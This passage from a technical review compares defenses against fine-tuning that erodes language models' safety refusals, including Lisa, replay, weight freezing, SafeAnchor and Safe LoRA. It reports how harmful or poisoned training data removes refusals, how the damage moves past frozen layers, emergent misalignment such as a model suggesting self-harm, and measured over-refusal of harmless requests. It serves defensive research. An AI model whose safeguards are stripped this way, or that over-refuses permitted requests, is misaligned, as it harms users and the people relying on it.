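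| Method | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.3% | 95.3% |
| Vaccine | 46.9% | 94.5% |
| Plain mixing | 43.3% | 95.3% |
| Alternation without the penalty | 46.1% | 95.2% |
| Penalty without alignment data | 32.5% | 87.0% |
| Lisa | 39.6% | 94.8% |
| Vaccine and Lisa together | 32.9% | 94.0% |

The model's harmful score before fine-tuning was 33.9%, so ordinary fine-tuning added about 14 points and fine-tuning with Lisa added about 6. Alternation without the penalty did worse than plain mixing, so Lisa's advantage comes from the penalty. Combining Vaccine and Lisa worked better than using either alone, but most of the combination's lead over Lisa comes from a lower score before fine-tuning (28.5%).

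The penalty without alignment data gave the lowest harmful score but lowered accuracy by 8 points, because it tied the weights to their starting point for the whole run. In Lisa the anchor moves with every cycle, so the model can learn more, but the penalty doesn't limit how far the weights move in total. On an endless stream of user data, the penalty would slow the drift, and only the alignment data would counteract it. This follows from the formulas, but Huang and colleagues tested only finite runs, in which Lisa's harmful score rose from 34.8% with 1,000 examples to 40.2% with 5,000.

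Accuracy fell more on harder tasks. When Llama-2-7B trained on school mathematics, Lisa lowered the harmful score from 52.3% to 36.8% and accuracy from 22.1% to 17.9%. With Mistral-7B, however, accuracy rose from 24.3% to 28.0%.

A run of 1,000 steps took 125 seconds with Lisa and 116 with ordinary fine-tuning, which Huang and colleagues report as an 8.3% increase. Lisa also used about 3 gigabytes more memory. But a tenth of Lisa's steps go to alignment data, so training on the user data for as many steps as in ordinary fine-tuning would take about 20% longer.

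### Lost refusals as forgetting

Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, a tendency called catastrophic forgetting. Alssum and colleagues treat refusal as one such skill and test remedies from continual learning, the field that studies how to train one model on a series of tasks.

They compared three families of methods. Regularization limits how the model changes. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) penalizes changes to weights that matter for safety, and LwF (learning without forgetting) penalizes changes in how the model represents the user's data internally. Replay stores some alignment examples and reuses them in later training. Model merging combines the weights from before and after fine-tuning. The merging method they tested, MagMax, keeps the larger change to each weight.

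Dark experience replay had the best overall balance of safety and accuracy. For each stored request *x*, it keeps the logits *z* of the safety-trained model, which are the raw scores the model gives every possible next token. Training then minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}\big[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{buffer}}\big[\|f_\theta(x) - z\|^2\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on user data. The second penalizes the difference between the current logits, *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), and the stored ones. A written refusal gives only one correct token at each position, while the stored logits also record the relative probability the old model assigned to each alternative.

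The researchers first safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned it on one task at a time, mixing in stored safety data equal to 5% of the task data. The table gives harmful scores. In the poisoned data, 10% of the examples were harmful.

| Method | Mathematics, benign | Code, benign | Mathematics, poisoned | Code, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 46.4% | 76.7% | 86.9% |
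| EWC | 44.8% | 8.7% | – | – |
| LwF | 2.7% | 4.3% | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 9.3% | – | – |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Plain mixing | – | – | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| Lisa | 0% | – | 1.8% | 1.2% |

On benign data, dark experience replay reduced mathematics accuracy from 24.8% to 22.0%. Another replay method, Refresh, had slightly lower harmful scores but lost 8 points of accuracy on film reviews.

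Lisa did about as well as dark experience replay on poisoned data with this model. But with Mistral-7B, Lisa's harmful score was 19.5%, compared with 7.1% for replay. With Gemma-2B, Lisa had a lower harmful score than replay (0.6% compared with 4.0%) but also lower mathematics accuracy (21.0% compared with 32.6%).

LwF uses no stored safety data and makes its comparisons only on the user's examples. Its poisoned scores match its benign ones to the decimal on all three tasks, which may be a copying error. At a harmful ratio of 0.2, its score on mathematics rose to 55.6%. Dark experience replay was still at 4.8% at a ratio of 0.3.

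Plain mixing worked far better here than in the experiments on Lisa. The two teams used different judges and training settings, but the alignment data may also matter. Huang and colleagues took this data from BeaverTails, the dataset that made safety worse in *DataRx*, while Alssum and colleagues used detailed refusals from WildJailbreak.

### A series of updates

*SafeAnchor* (2026) reports that the safety score of Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6 over three rounds of ordinary LoRA training on different subjects.

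Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested whether replay prevents this. They trained two models on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another, in six different orders. All the task data was benign, but ordinary training left both models more harmful in every order. With each round of 5,000 task examples, they replayed the same 500 safety examples: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers.

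They separated two effects of replay. Training on the stored answers teaches the model to give those answers, while matching the stored logits teaches it to behave as the original model did. The results are averages over three of the orders. The refusal figures come from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Training | Mistral-7B, harmful score | Mistral-7B, harmless requests refused | Llama-3-8B, harmful score | Llama-3-8B, harmless requests refused |
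|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Ordinary | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Stored answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Stored logits | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

Matching logits preserved the original model's faults along with its refusals. Mistral-7B complied with about half the harmful requests before training and almost as many afterwards. Dark experience replay worked so well for Alssum and colleagues partly because they started from a model with recent safety training.

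Training on the stored answers made the models much safer but also much more likely to refuse harmless requests. On a harder set, Mistral-7B's refusals of harmless requests rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (2026) combines the two kinds of error in one score,

$$S = \text{harmful requests refused} - \gamma \times \text{harmless requests refused}$$

where γ sets how much an unnecessary refusal costs. Suppose γ = 1 and every answer without harmful content counts as a refusal. With XSTest, Mistral-7B would score 71 after training on stored answers and 45 after matching logits. With the harder set, the scores would be 33 and 35. The choice between the methods therefore depends heavily on which harmless requests a provider's users actually make.

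Task accuracy was about the same under every kind of training, so it did not reveal any of this. In a system that learns from feedback, users might complain about the extra refusals, and training on those complaints would counteract the safety data.

### Emergent misalignment

Some training data does harm without containing any harmful requests. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of subtly bad answers, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In one case, a model trained on insecure code suggested self-harm when asked an everyday lifestyle question.

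Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested five defenses that a provider can apply during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of about 5,400 examples each, one of insecure code and the others of bad legal, medical and security advice. Another model then judged Qwen's answers to general questions and to new questions from the same field as the training data.

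Two of the defenses penalize drift: the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty applies to drift from a reference model's output probabilities, and LDIFS applies to drift in the model's internal features. A third adds a "persona vector" for evil to the model's internal activity during training, so that the weights don't have to move in that direction to fit the bad answers. The fourth, inoculation prompting, does something similar by telling the model during training that it is an evil assistant. The fifth mixes in ordinary requests with good answers, equal to 5% of the training data.

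Kaczér and colleagues also improved the mixing by choosing examples that misaligned models find hard to predict. For each example, they compared the average loss of several misaligned models, *L*<sub>mis</sub>, with that of the aligned model, *L*<sub>al</sub>:

$$s = \frac{L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{al}}}{L_{\text{al}} + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant ε keeps very low losses from dominating the ranking. Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals. Training on these made the model's answers less coherent, so the researchers removed them.

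The percentages below are averages over the four datasets.

| Defense | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, same field | Incoherent answers, general questions | Cost in harmless training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | – |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | Could not learn arithmetic with redefined symbols |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% | None found |
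| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% | Stopped the model from learning mathematics by reinforcement learning |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% | None found |
| Random mixing | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% | 5% more training |
| Selected mixing | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% | 5% more training, plus scoring the examples once |

The persona vector did the most damage to harmless training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics normally raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, but with a strong persona vector, accuracy fell to 38%. The KL penalty only slightly reduced the gain in mathematics, and it did not hinder the 7B model in learning to answer questions in Faroese, so the redefined arithmetic may exaggerate how much the penalty interferes with learning.

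Selected mixing looks best if the provider wants to let customers train narrow behavior. Kaczér and colleagues count allowing such training as a benefit, but it would be a serious failure in a shared model. Mixing stopped the bad answers from spreading to other subjects, but after training on insecure code, the model still gave misaligned answers to 53% of coding questions. Mixing was also somewhat less effective in a 32-billion-parameter model. All the results for misaligned answers come from single runs.

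### Computation in small and large updates

Suppose a service takes five training steps on a request before answering. Lisa's default ratio would call for about half an alignment step, but the minimum is one. Adding one step of the same size increases both the training computation and the time the user waits for training by a fifth. Pairing every user step with an alignment step doubles both.

Adding 500 alignment steps to a scheduled update of 10,000 steps takes less than 5% of the total computation, and no user is waiting for a response while the update runs. Even in Composer's five-hour cycle, 5% more training would add at most 15 minutes.

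No experiment shows whether one alignment step could offset five harmful ones. In the closest test, which used Lisa on only harmful examples, 5,000 in all, the harmful score rose from 33.9% to 44.1%, compared with 52.6% under ordinary fine-tuning. Roughly 2,000 alignment steps therefore prevented less than half of the increase. A service can skip training on suspicious requests, so mixing in safety data would be more useful for temporary updates that look harmless but still weaken refusals, as prompt-only training did in the tests by Antonelli and colleagues.

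The order of the steps could also matter. Lisa ends each cycle by training on user data, but in a live update the model answers immediately afterwards. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite an earlier experiment in which safety suffered more when task training came after safety training than when it came before. A service might therefore do better to run its alignment step last, though this could undo some of what the model had just learned from the request.

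Personal updates may use so little data that a fixed percentage of safety examples is too few. If an email assistant trains each night on 20 corrected drafts, 5% is a single example. Alssum and colleagues found that 50 safety examples protected almost as well as 250, but those runs had 5,000 task examples. Adding 50 safety examples to the 20 drafts would devote 71% of each user's nightly training computation to safety. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the computation Lisa requires grows with the number of fine-tuning requests.

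Storage is less of an obstacle, since all users can share one set of stored logits. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the logits for a 200-token answer take about 13 megabytes at two bytes per number, and 250 such answers take about 3 gigabytes.

Some live systems already use replay for reasons other than safety. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that continues to train agents after deployment and stores their past attempts in a buffer to learn more from each one. The buffer could also hold alignment examples.

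Systems that learn from rewards need a further change, because Lisa works only with supervised training. Kaczér and colleagues alternated batches of reinforcement learning with supervised batches of good answers in their mathematics experiment. Accuracy was 91.3% with 5% mixing and 90.7% without, so the two kinds of training can be combined without reducing accuracy. They did not measure whether the mixing kept the model safe.

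### What fixed safety data leaves out

A fixed set of examples can protect against some requests it does not contain. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested their models on three other collections of harmful requests, and Mistral-7B had harmful scores between 0.7% and 8.3% after training on both stored answers and logits. But these were direct requests in English, much like the stored ones, and the models had gone through only three updates. Users of a live product may bring new languages, tools and kinds of misuse for years. *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* recommends that companies check their safety tests against their policies and update both together. Companies would need to do the same with the replayed examples.

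Some kinds of damage also have little to do with refusals. The attackers in *LLM Hypnosis* used votes to make a model treat false financial news as true and write insecure code. Training a model to refuse requests for malware doesn't teach it to check a website's security certificate, and the results of Kaczér and colleagues suggest that training on general good answers doesn't either. A provider could mix in examples of secure code, but only for flaws it had thought of, and it cannot store a correct version of every fact. The KL penalty covers more because it resists any change in behavior, including useful changes. It roughly halved the share of misaligned answers to coding questions.

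The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a need for more than replaying refusals. Safety training currently comes near the end of a model's development, and the post argues that learning during deployment takes away this "last-mover advantage". A model would then do much of its training on data that nobody selected with alignment in mind. The post compares this to people becoming less honest about how they spend their time when their work rewards billable hours.

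The post proposes continued character training, in which the developer does a small amount of character training every day before redeploying the model. Character training aims to give a model stable values and traits, so it might counter problems such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, which stored refusals would hardly affect. The post also suggests that developers could quickly retrain a model when they see it behave badly in a new situation, which would keep the safety data up to date. It reports no experiments, and it cautions that a method that is good at teaching a model new skills during deployment may not be equally good at keeping it aligned. The amount of daily character training would also have to depend on how much the model had learned from users that day.

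## Freezing safety-critical parameters and restricting updates

Replay depends on stored examples that cover what users ask for. A provider can also restrict the update by freezing the weights that refusals depend on, or by limiting how far and in which directions the other weights move. These limits apply regardless of what the users' data contains.

### Locating the weights behind refusals

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched two Llama-2 chat models for weights that matter for refusals but not for general ability. They used one set of harmful requests with the model's own refusals and another of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. For each weight *W*<sub>ij</sub> and each dataset *D*, they computed an importance score:

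$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\left|\,W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

Here *L*(*x*) is the loss on the answer. The product estimates how much setting the weight to zero would change the loss, so a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1.

The weights with the highest safety scores turned out to matter for nearly everything. Removing them from the 7-billion-parameter model ended its refusals but also cut its average accuracy on six standard tests from 58% to about 35%. Wei and colleagues therefore took the top *q*% of weights for safety, *S*<sup>s</sup>(*q*), and left out any that were also in the top *p*% for ordinary instructions, *S*<sup>u</sup>(*p*):

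$$S(p,q) = S^{s}(q) - S^{u}(p)$$

This left less than 3% of the model's weights. Setting them to zero raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 0% to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 50%.

### Why freezing them failed

The obvious defense is to freeze these weights. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on small numbers of benign Alpaca examples while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model then answered, counting any response without a stock refusal phrase as an answer.

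| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two-thirds of the model, over 20 times the share identified as safety-critical, made little difference after fine-tuning on 50 examples. It helped noticeably only with ten examples.

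Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. Their removal experiment had shown that the critical weights are necessary for refusal, but not that they are sufficient. Suppose a model refuses whenever *a* + *b* is positive, where *a* comes from the critical weights and *b* from all the others. At first *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. Setting *a* to zero ends the refusals, but so does freezing *a* at 2 while training lowers *b* to −3.

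Huang and colleagues cite a later study of multilingual models that supports this explanation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, provide more direct evidence. They ran a safety-trained model and a harmfully fine-tuned copy on the same text, and overwrote the copy's hidden state at one layer with the original's. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusals returned when they did this at about layer 15. They then froze layers 0 to 17 of the original model and fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples. The refusal rate still fell from over 90% to almost zero. Overwriting the hidden state now restored refusals only from layer 27 or 28, so the damage had moved to layers that were not frozen.

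Similar freezes failed in five other models, where the refusal rate ended between 0% and 4%. The answers became somewhat less harmful, however. Across the six models, the share of answers that a safety classifier rated safe even though they contained no refusal rose from 7% to 30%. Most of these answers included a legal or ethical warning.

### SPPFT and Freeze+

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models*, froze whole layers instead of scattered weights. They identified a run of middle layers that distinguish malicious requests from normal ones. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, these are layers 6 to 14. Their method, SPPFT (safely partial-parameter fine-tuning), keeps these layers fixed and trains the rest. The conference version, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, describes how they found where these layers begin and end by scaling the layers' parameters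 and using the model's tendency to refuse harmless requests.

Freeze+ works with units larger than single weights. Huang and colleagues describe it as sorting these units into those that matter only for safety, only for usefulness, for both, or for neither. Its project page, *Superficial SA Hypothesis*, reports good results from freezing 7.5% of the model's components.

SPPFT's success and the failures Lee and colleagues report are compatible because the training data differed. The original SPPFT abstract covers damage from normal data and non-malicious backdoor data. Huang and colleagues say SPPFT was also tested on harmful data, but Lee and colleagues say it was tested only on backdoor and ordinary instruction data. When Lee and colleagues froze the published SPPFT layers in four models and trained on 100 harmful examples, the refusal rate fell from over 92% to between 0% and 19%. Freezing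 the same number of other layers worked about as well as freezing the published ones.

Freeze+ is harder to reconcile with the results of Wei and colleagues, since both teams fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on benign data. The teams froze different parameters and may also have differed in how hard they trained. Without any freezing, Wei and colleagues' model complied with 94% of harmful requests after training on 100 Alpaca examples, whereas in the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues the rate was only 16.1% after a pass over the whole Alpaca dataset. Qi and colleagues' stricter judging explains part of this gap, but the gap also suggests that Wei and colleagues' training changed the model much more. A freeze that fails under such training might hold under milder settings.

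A newer method, WSR-Tune, rewrites the weights in different coordinates before freezing some of them. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) reports tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on school mathematics. Attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time with 1% of the coefficients frozen, 6.9% with 10%, 8.1% with 30% and 5.1% with 50%. The share frozen made little difference, but because the comparison starts at 1%, it doesn't show whether freezing or the change of coordinates contributed more to the defense.

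Freezing can help when harmful data is rare. In Llama 3.1 8B, Lee and colleagues' freeze protected the model against ten harmful examples but not 25. When they trained on mixed sets of 100 examples with 5% harmful data, the frozen model learned its task and still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests. With 15% harmful data, it refused only 8% to 14%. A freeze could therefore protect a customer who uploads a few bad examples by accident, but an attacker can supply more.

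### Limiting distance and averaging weights

A softer restriction lets every weight change but penalizes distance from a reference model. That distance can be measured in output probabilities or internal features, both of which Kaczér and colleagues tested, or in the weights themselves. Huang and colleagues also describe a version that focuses on the first few tokens of an answer, because these often determine whether the model refuses.

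*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) found that models whose weights had moved farther during fine-tuning complied with more harmful requests. In its experiments, adding random noise to the weights eliminated refusals before general ability fell much. Other researchers describe a "safety basin" around the original weights. According to *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), random changes inside the basin leave safety intact, but fine-tuning moves the weights out of it.

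Kim and colleagues argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage from benign data. They compared several remedies on Llama-2-7B-Chat, checking for stock refusal phrases to count harmful answers and rating answer quality on a 10-point scale.

| Training | Dolly, harmful answers | Dolly, quality | Alpaca, harmful answers | Alpaca, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.0% | 4.46 | 18.5% | 4.98 |
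| Best settings found | 4.6% | 4.89 | 8.1% | 4.67 |
| Distance penalty on weights | 14.4% | 3.81 | 18.5% | 4.13 |
| Replay of safety data | 4.8% | 4.30 | 9.8% | 4.97 |
| Weight averaging | 2.7% | 4.33 | 3.1% | 5.38 |

The distance penalty lowered quality and hardly improved safety. It penalizes all weight changes of the same size equally, although changes in some directions do far more harm. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues trained only the last four of Llama's 32 layers, the total change in the weights was 55% as large as in unrestricted training, but refusals still vanished.

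Weight averaging did best on harmful answers. It keeps a running average of the weights during training:

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Here θ<sub>t</sub> is the weights after step *t*, and η is the share of the new average that comes from the old one. Setting η to 0.25 gave the best balance of safety and quality. The approach needs no safety data and little extra computation. It was less effective against jailbreaks. After training on Dolly, it reduced the share that worked from 57.5% to 37.3%.

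Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to knowledge retained from the original weights, but the formula makes this doubtful. The original weights' share of the average after *t* steps is η<sup>t</sup>, which at η = 0.25 is below 0.1% after five steps. After that, the average closely tracks the model's current weights. If training instead continues from the averaged weights, each step is a quarter shorter, and smaller steps might explain part of the gain. Neither method would keep a model near its starting point over months of updates.

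### How SafeAnchor restricts each update

Most of these experiments involve a single training run. *SafeAnchor* (April 2026) describes a method for models that companies adapt to one field after another. The method looks for safety-critical directions in weight space instead of individual weights, and locates them again after each adaptation.

SafeAnchor starts with 500 examples that include refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to benign ones. For each layer of a LoRA adapter, it computes the gradient of the log-probability of each answer, *g*<sub>n</sub>, and combines the gradients into a Fisher information matrix:

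$$F = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{n=1}^{500} g_n\, g_n^{\top}$$

The main eigenvectors of *F* are the directions in which a small change to the adapter most affects these answers. SafeAnchor keeps enough of them to cover 90% of the sum of the eigenvalues, an average of about eight per layer. An adapter for one of Llama's attention matrices has 131,072 parameters, so this leaves almost all of the space free for learning.

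During training, the method removes the part of each gradient that lies along the protected directions, which form the columns of a matrix *V*:

$$\tilde g = g - VV^{\top}g$$

With two parameters and a protected direction of (1, 0), a gradient of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). SafeAnchor restores some of the removed part in layers where the Fisher values are low, so the model can learn more there. It also adds a penalty if the model's output probabilities on the safety examples drift from what they were after training on the previous field.

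After the model trains on each field, SafeAnchor tests it on 200 other harmful requests. If the refusal rate has dropped more than 5% below the original model's, the model trains for another 200 steps on a mixture of safety and field data. This extra training happened three times in 15 adaptations. Finally, SafeAnchor recomputes the protected directions, merges them with the old ones and keeps the strongest.

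Most of the safety gain came from the projection, which raised the final safety score of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 43.6 to 82.4. Adding the penalty and the repair step raised it further, to 85.2. A strict projection that restored none of the gradient scored only 79.6, even though letting less safety-relevant movement through should make a model safer. The paper does not explain this result.

### Loss of safety over five fields

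The main experiments trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on medicine, then law, then code, with three passes over 5,000 examples in each field. A longer test on Llama added finance and science. The table gives Llama's safety score after training on each field, averaged over five runs. SafeGrad, designed for a single fine-tuning run, removes the part of a gradient that conflicts with safety training. Plain mixing adds 10% safety data.

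| Method | Original | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Plain mixing | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeGrad lost 7.3 points in the first field, which might look acceptable in a single-run test, but it had lost 37.1 after five fields. The data was ordinary professional material, so this is good evidence that safety can erode steadily without an attacker. The order of the first three fields hardly mattered, since ordinary training ended between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders.

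Other defenses for single runs did worse than SafeGrad. After three fields, Vaccine scored 58.9 and Safe LoRA, a method that repairs finished weights, scored 61.3. The experimenters applied Vaccine once, before the first field, as it was designed to be used, and Safe LoRA after every field. SafeAnchor averaged 61.4 on the three professional tasks, close to ordinary LoRA's 62.7. The pattern was the same on Mistral, where the final safety score was 39.2 for ordinary LoRA and 82.6 for SafeAnchor.

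Some of SafeAnchor's lead over plain mixing may come from the choice of safety data, because the mixed examples came from BeaverTails, which had done poorly in *DataRx*. The absolute safety scores are also less reliable than comparisons between methods, which all used the same score. That score is an average of the refusal rate, a truthfulness score and a score for lack of bias, but the paper also reports the original model's average, 91.4, as its refusal rate in the 200-request test.

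SafeAnchor slows the erosion but still loses about two points per field. At that rate, its score would take about 24 updates to fall to 43.6, the level that ordinary training reached after three. A product that updated every five hours would reach that level in five days. A live product's score could fall at a very different rate, because each update in the experiment introduced a new field, while successive updates to a product may train on similar work.

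### Measuring erosion from a fixed starting point

A company that compares each version only with the one before can miss small safety losses that add up. Suppose it accepts any release that keeps at least 95% of the previous version's refusal rate. After 14 releases, the model could have lost more than half of its refusals without failing a check, because 0.95<sup>14</sup> is about 0.49. SafeAnchor avoids this by comparing refusal rates with those of the original model. However, its penalty on output probabilities uses the model from the previous field as the reference, so that reference changes with each new field.

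Small losses are also hard to detect. With 200 test requests and a refusal rate of about 91%, the standard error is about two percentage points, as large as SafeAnchor's typical loss per field. Reusing the same requests reduces the noise, but a company would still need a larger test or results from several releases to recognize a slow decline.

### Restricted updates in live systems

A freeze suits live training because it adds almost no computation, doesn't require inspecting users' inputs, and acts on the gradient, so it works with reinforcement learning as well as supervised training. SafeAnchor's projection made each training step about 18% slower. Locating the directions took another 12 minutes per field for a 7-billion-parameter model on two data-center GPUs, and the safety test took five minutes. These delays would be acceptable in a scheduled shared update but too long for a user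 waiting for an answer.

With temporary updates, the provider needs to locate the directions only once. Every request starts from the same original weights, so the parameters that mattered for refusals when the provider located them still matter at the start of each update. Each update also uses little data, and Lee and colleagues' freeze withstood ten harmful examples in one model, so a freeze is worth testing against the five-example attacks of Antonelli and colleagues. It may still fail, because those attacks used different training settings and the number of examples that Lee and colleagues' freeze could withstand varied between models.

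When the provider keeps the updates, the relevant directions change, so their old locations remain useful for a while but need updating. *SafeAnchor* measured the average cosine similarity between the protected directions before and after training. It was 0.91 after medicine and 0.82 over all three fields, compared with 0.006 for random directions. A cosine of 0.82 corresponds to a rotation of about 35 degrees, so a projection based on the old direction would let through 57% of the length of a gradient that pointed exactly along the new one. Locating the directions only once lowered the final safety score from 85.2 to 80.1.

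*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* disputes the more basic assumption that safety occupies a separate set of directions. If the directions for safety and general ability overlap heavily, a provider has to choose between protecting refusals and letting the model learn.

A series of permitted updates can also travel far. SafeAnchor protects the directions with the most Fisher information, but movement in the others still has some effect. Suppose the safety loss starts at a minimum and curves upward slightly in a permitted direction, with curvature *h*. If *T* updates of length *d* all push the same way, the loss rises by about

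$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,(Td)^2$$

Ten such updates do 100 times as much damage as one. If the updates are at right angles to each other, the total damage is about ½*hTd*², so ten do only ten times as much as one. Training on medicine, law and code probably pushed the model in partly different directions. Users who keep rewarding the same behavior might push it in one direction for months, so SafeAnchor's roughly linear losses may understate the damage to a shared model.

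The optimizer can also reintroduce movement along a protected direction. SafeAnchor's experiments used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's gradient separately. Suppose the protected direction is (1, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −1), at right angles to it. If AdamW halves the first number, the update becomes (0.5, −1), which points partly along the protected direction. A provider could prevent this by projecting the update after the rescaling. Freezing individual weights also avoids the problem, provided the optimizer excludes them completely.

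Defenses can also fail during long training runs on harmful data. *Safety Anchor* (2026), which describes a different method from *SafeAnchor* despite the similar name, trained models for 50 passes over mixtures of benign and harmful examples. Some existing defenses failed by the fifth pass, while its own method held throughout. *SafeAnchor* reports no comparable test with harmful training data.

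A provider can limit how far the weights move in total by pulling them back toward the original after every update. If each update moves the model a distance *d* in the same direction and the provider then removes a tenth of the total distance, the model is never farther than 9*d* from the original after each pull. Kim and colleagues found that mixing the original weights back into a fine-tuned model reduced harmful answers. But each pull also erases a tenth of everything else the model has learned, so users would have to keep teaching it the same things. A certified region of weights, inside which a safety property provably holds, would give a firmer basis for choosing the limit.

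Locating new directions takes 12 minutes per adapter on a pair of GPUs, so doing it for 10,000 users would take 2,000 hours of computing every night. Since each user's adapter starts from the same base model, a provider could instead reuse the original directions and periodically retrain the adapter from scratch on the user's recent data. This would limit how far the directions could rotate, but the provider would have to store that data, and each retraining would train the adapter on any harmful examples in it again.

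## Safe LoRA and Antidote, which repair a model after training

Restricting every update can block useful learning as well as harmful learning. A provider can instead train without restrictions and repair the weights afterward. Safe LoRA changes the direction of the update, and Antidote deletes weights.

### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start with two versions of a model, one with safety training and one without. For open models, these are usually the published chat and base versions. Subtracting their weights in each layer gives an alignment matrix:

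$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$$

*V* records how safety training, along with the rest of the chat training, moved that layer. After a customer's fine-tuning has added an update Δ*W*, Safe LoRA computes its projection onto the space that *V* spans:

$$\hat C = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{proj}} = \hat C\,\Delta W$$

The projection keeps the part of the update that lies in this space and drops the rest. Doing this everywhere could remove much of what the customer wanted, so Safe LoRA replaces the update only in layers where it departs too far from its projection. The test is whether their cosine similarity is below a threshold τ:

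$$\frac{\langle \Delta W,\ \hat C\,\Delta W\rangle}{\|\Delta W\|\ \|\hat C\,\Delta W\|} < \tau$$

Suppose a layer has only two weights and safety training moved them in the direction (1, 0). An update of (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0) and a cosine of 0.6. This is above τ = 0.35, a value from one of the experiments, so Safe LoRA keeps the update unchanged. An update of (1, 4) has the projection (1, 0) and a cosine of 0.24, which is below τ, so Safe LoRA replaces it with (1, 0).

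However, an update that directly reverses the safety training can pass through the formula unchanged. For example, an update of (−3, 0) equals its own projection, so its cosine is 1. SafeAnchor does nearly the opposite of Safe LoRA, since it removes movement along the directions that matter most for safety.

Hsu and colleagues also use a faster formula, *C* = *VV*<sup>⊤</sup>/‖*V*‖, which takes 0.009 seconds to compute instead of 2.2. It changes the size of the update as well as its direction. If safety training had moved the first weight by only 0.1 and left the second unchanged, the faster formula would turn the update (1, 4) into (0.1, 0), while the slower one would turn it into (1, 0). Some of the protection may come from shrinking the update.

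The table shows the share of harmful requests that models answered without a stock refusal phrase. The summary data consisted of 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples.

| Model and training data | Original | After fine-tuning | After Safe LoRA | Usefulness, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 harmful examples | 3.0% | 95.8% | 3.0% | 4.54 → 6.34 out of 10 |
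| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca (benign) | 3.0% | 86.7% | 6.7% | 5.06 → 5.62 out of 10 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, summaries | 3.0% | 45.5% | 8.8% | 50.7% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, summaries | 6.4% | 20.6% | 10.3% | 49.4% → 49.0% |
| Gemma, summaries | 2.1% | 93.3% | 32.4% | 50.0% → 46.5% |

In the first row, Hsu and colleagues projected every layer that had an adapter. The repaired model had the same rate of harmful answers as the original and almost the same usefulness (the original scored 6.31), so the repair may have undone nearly all of the training. Undoing the training is fine when all the data is harmful, but this result gives little evidence about whether the repair can keep useful lessons.

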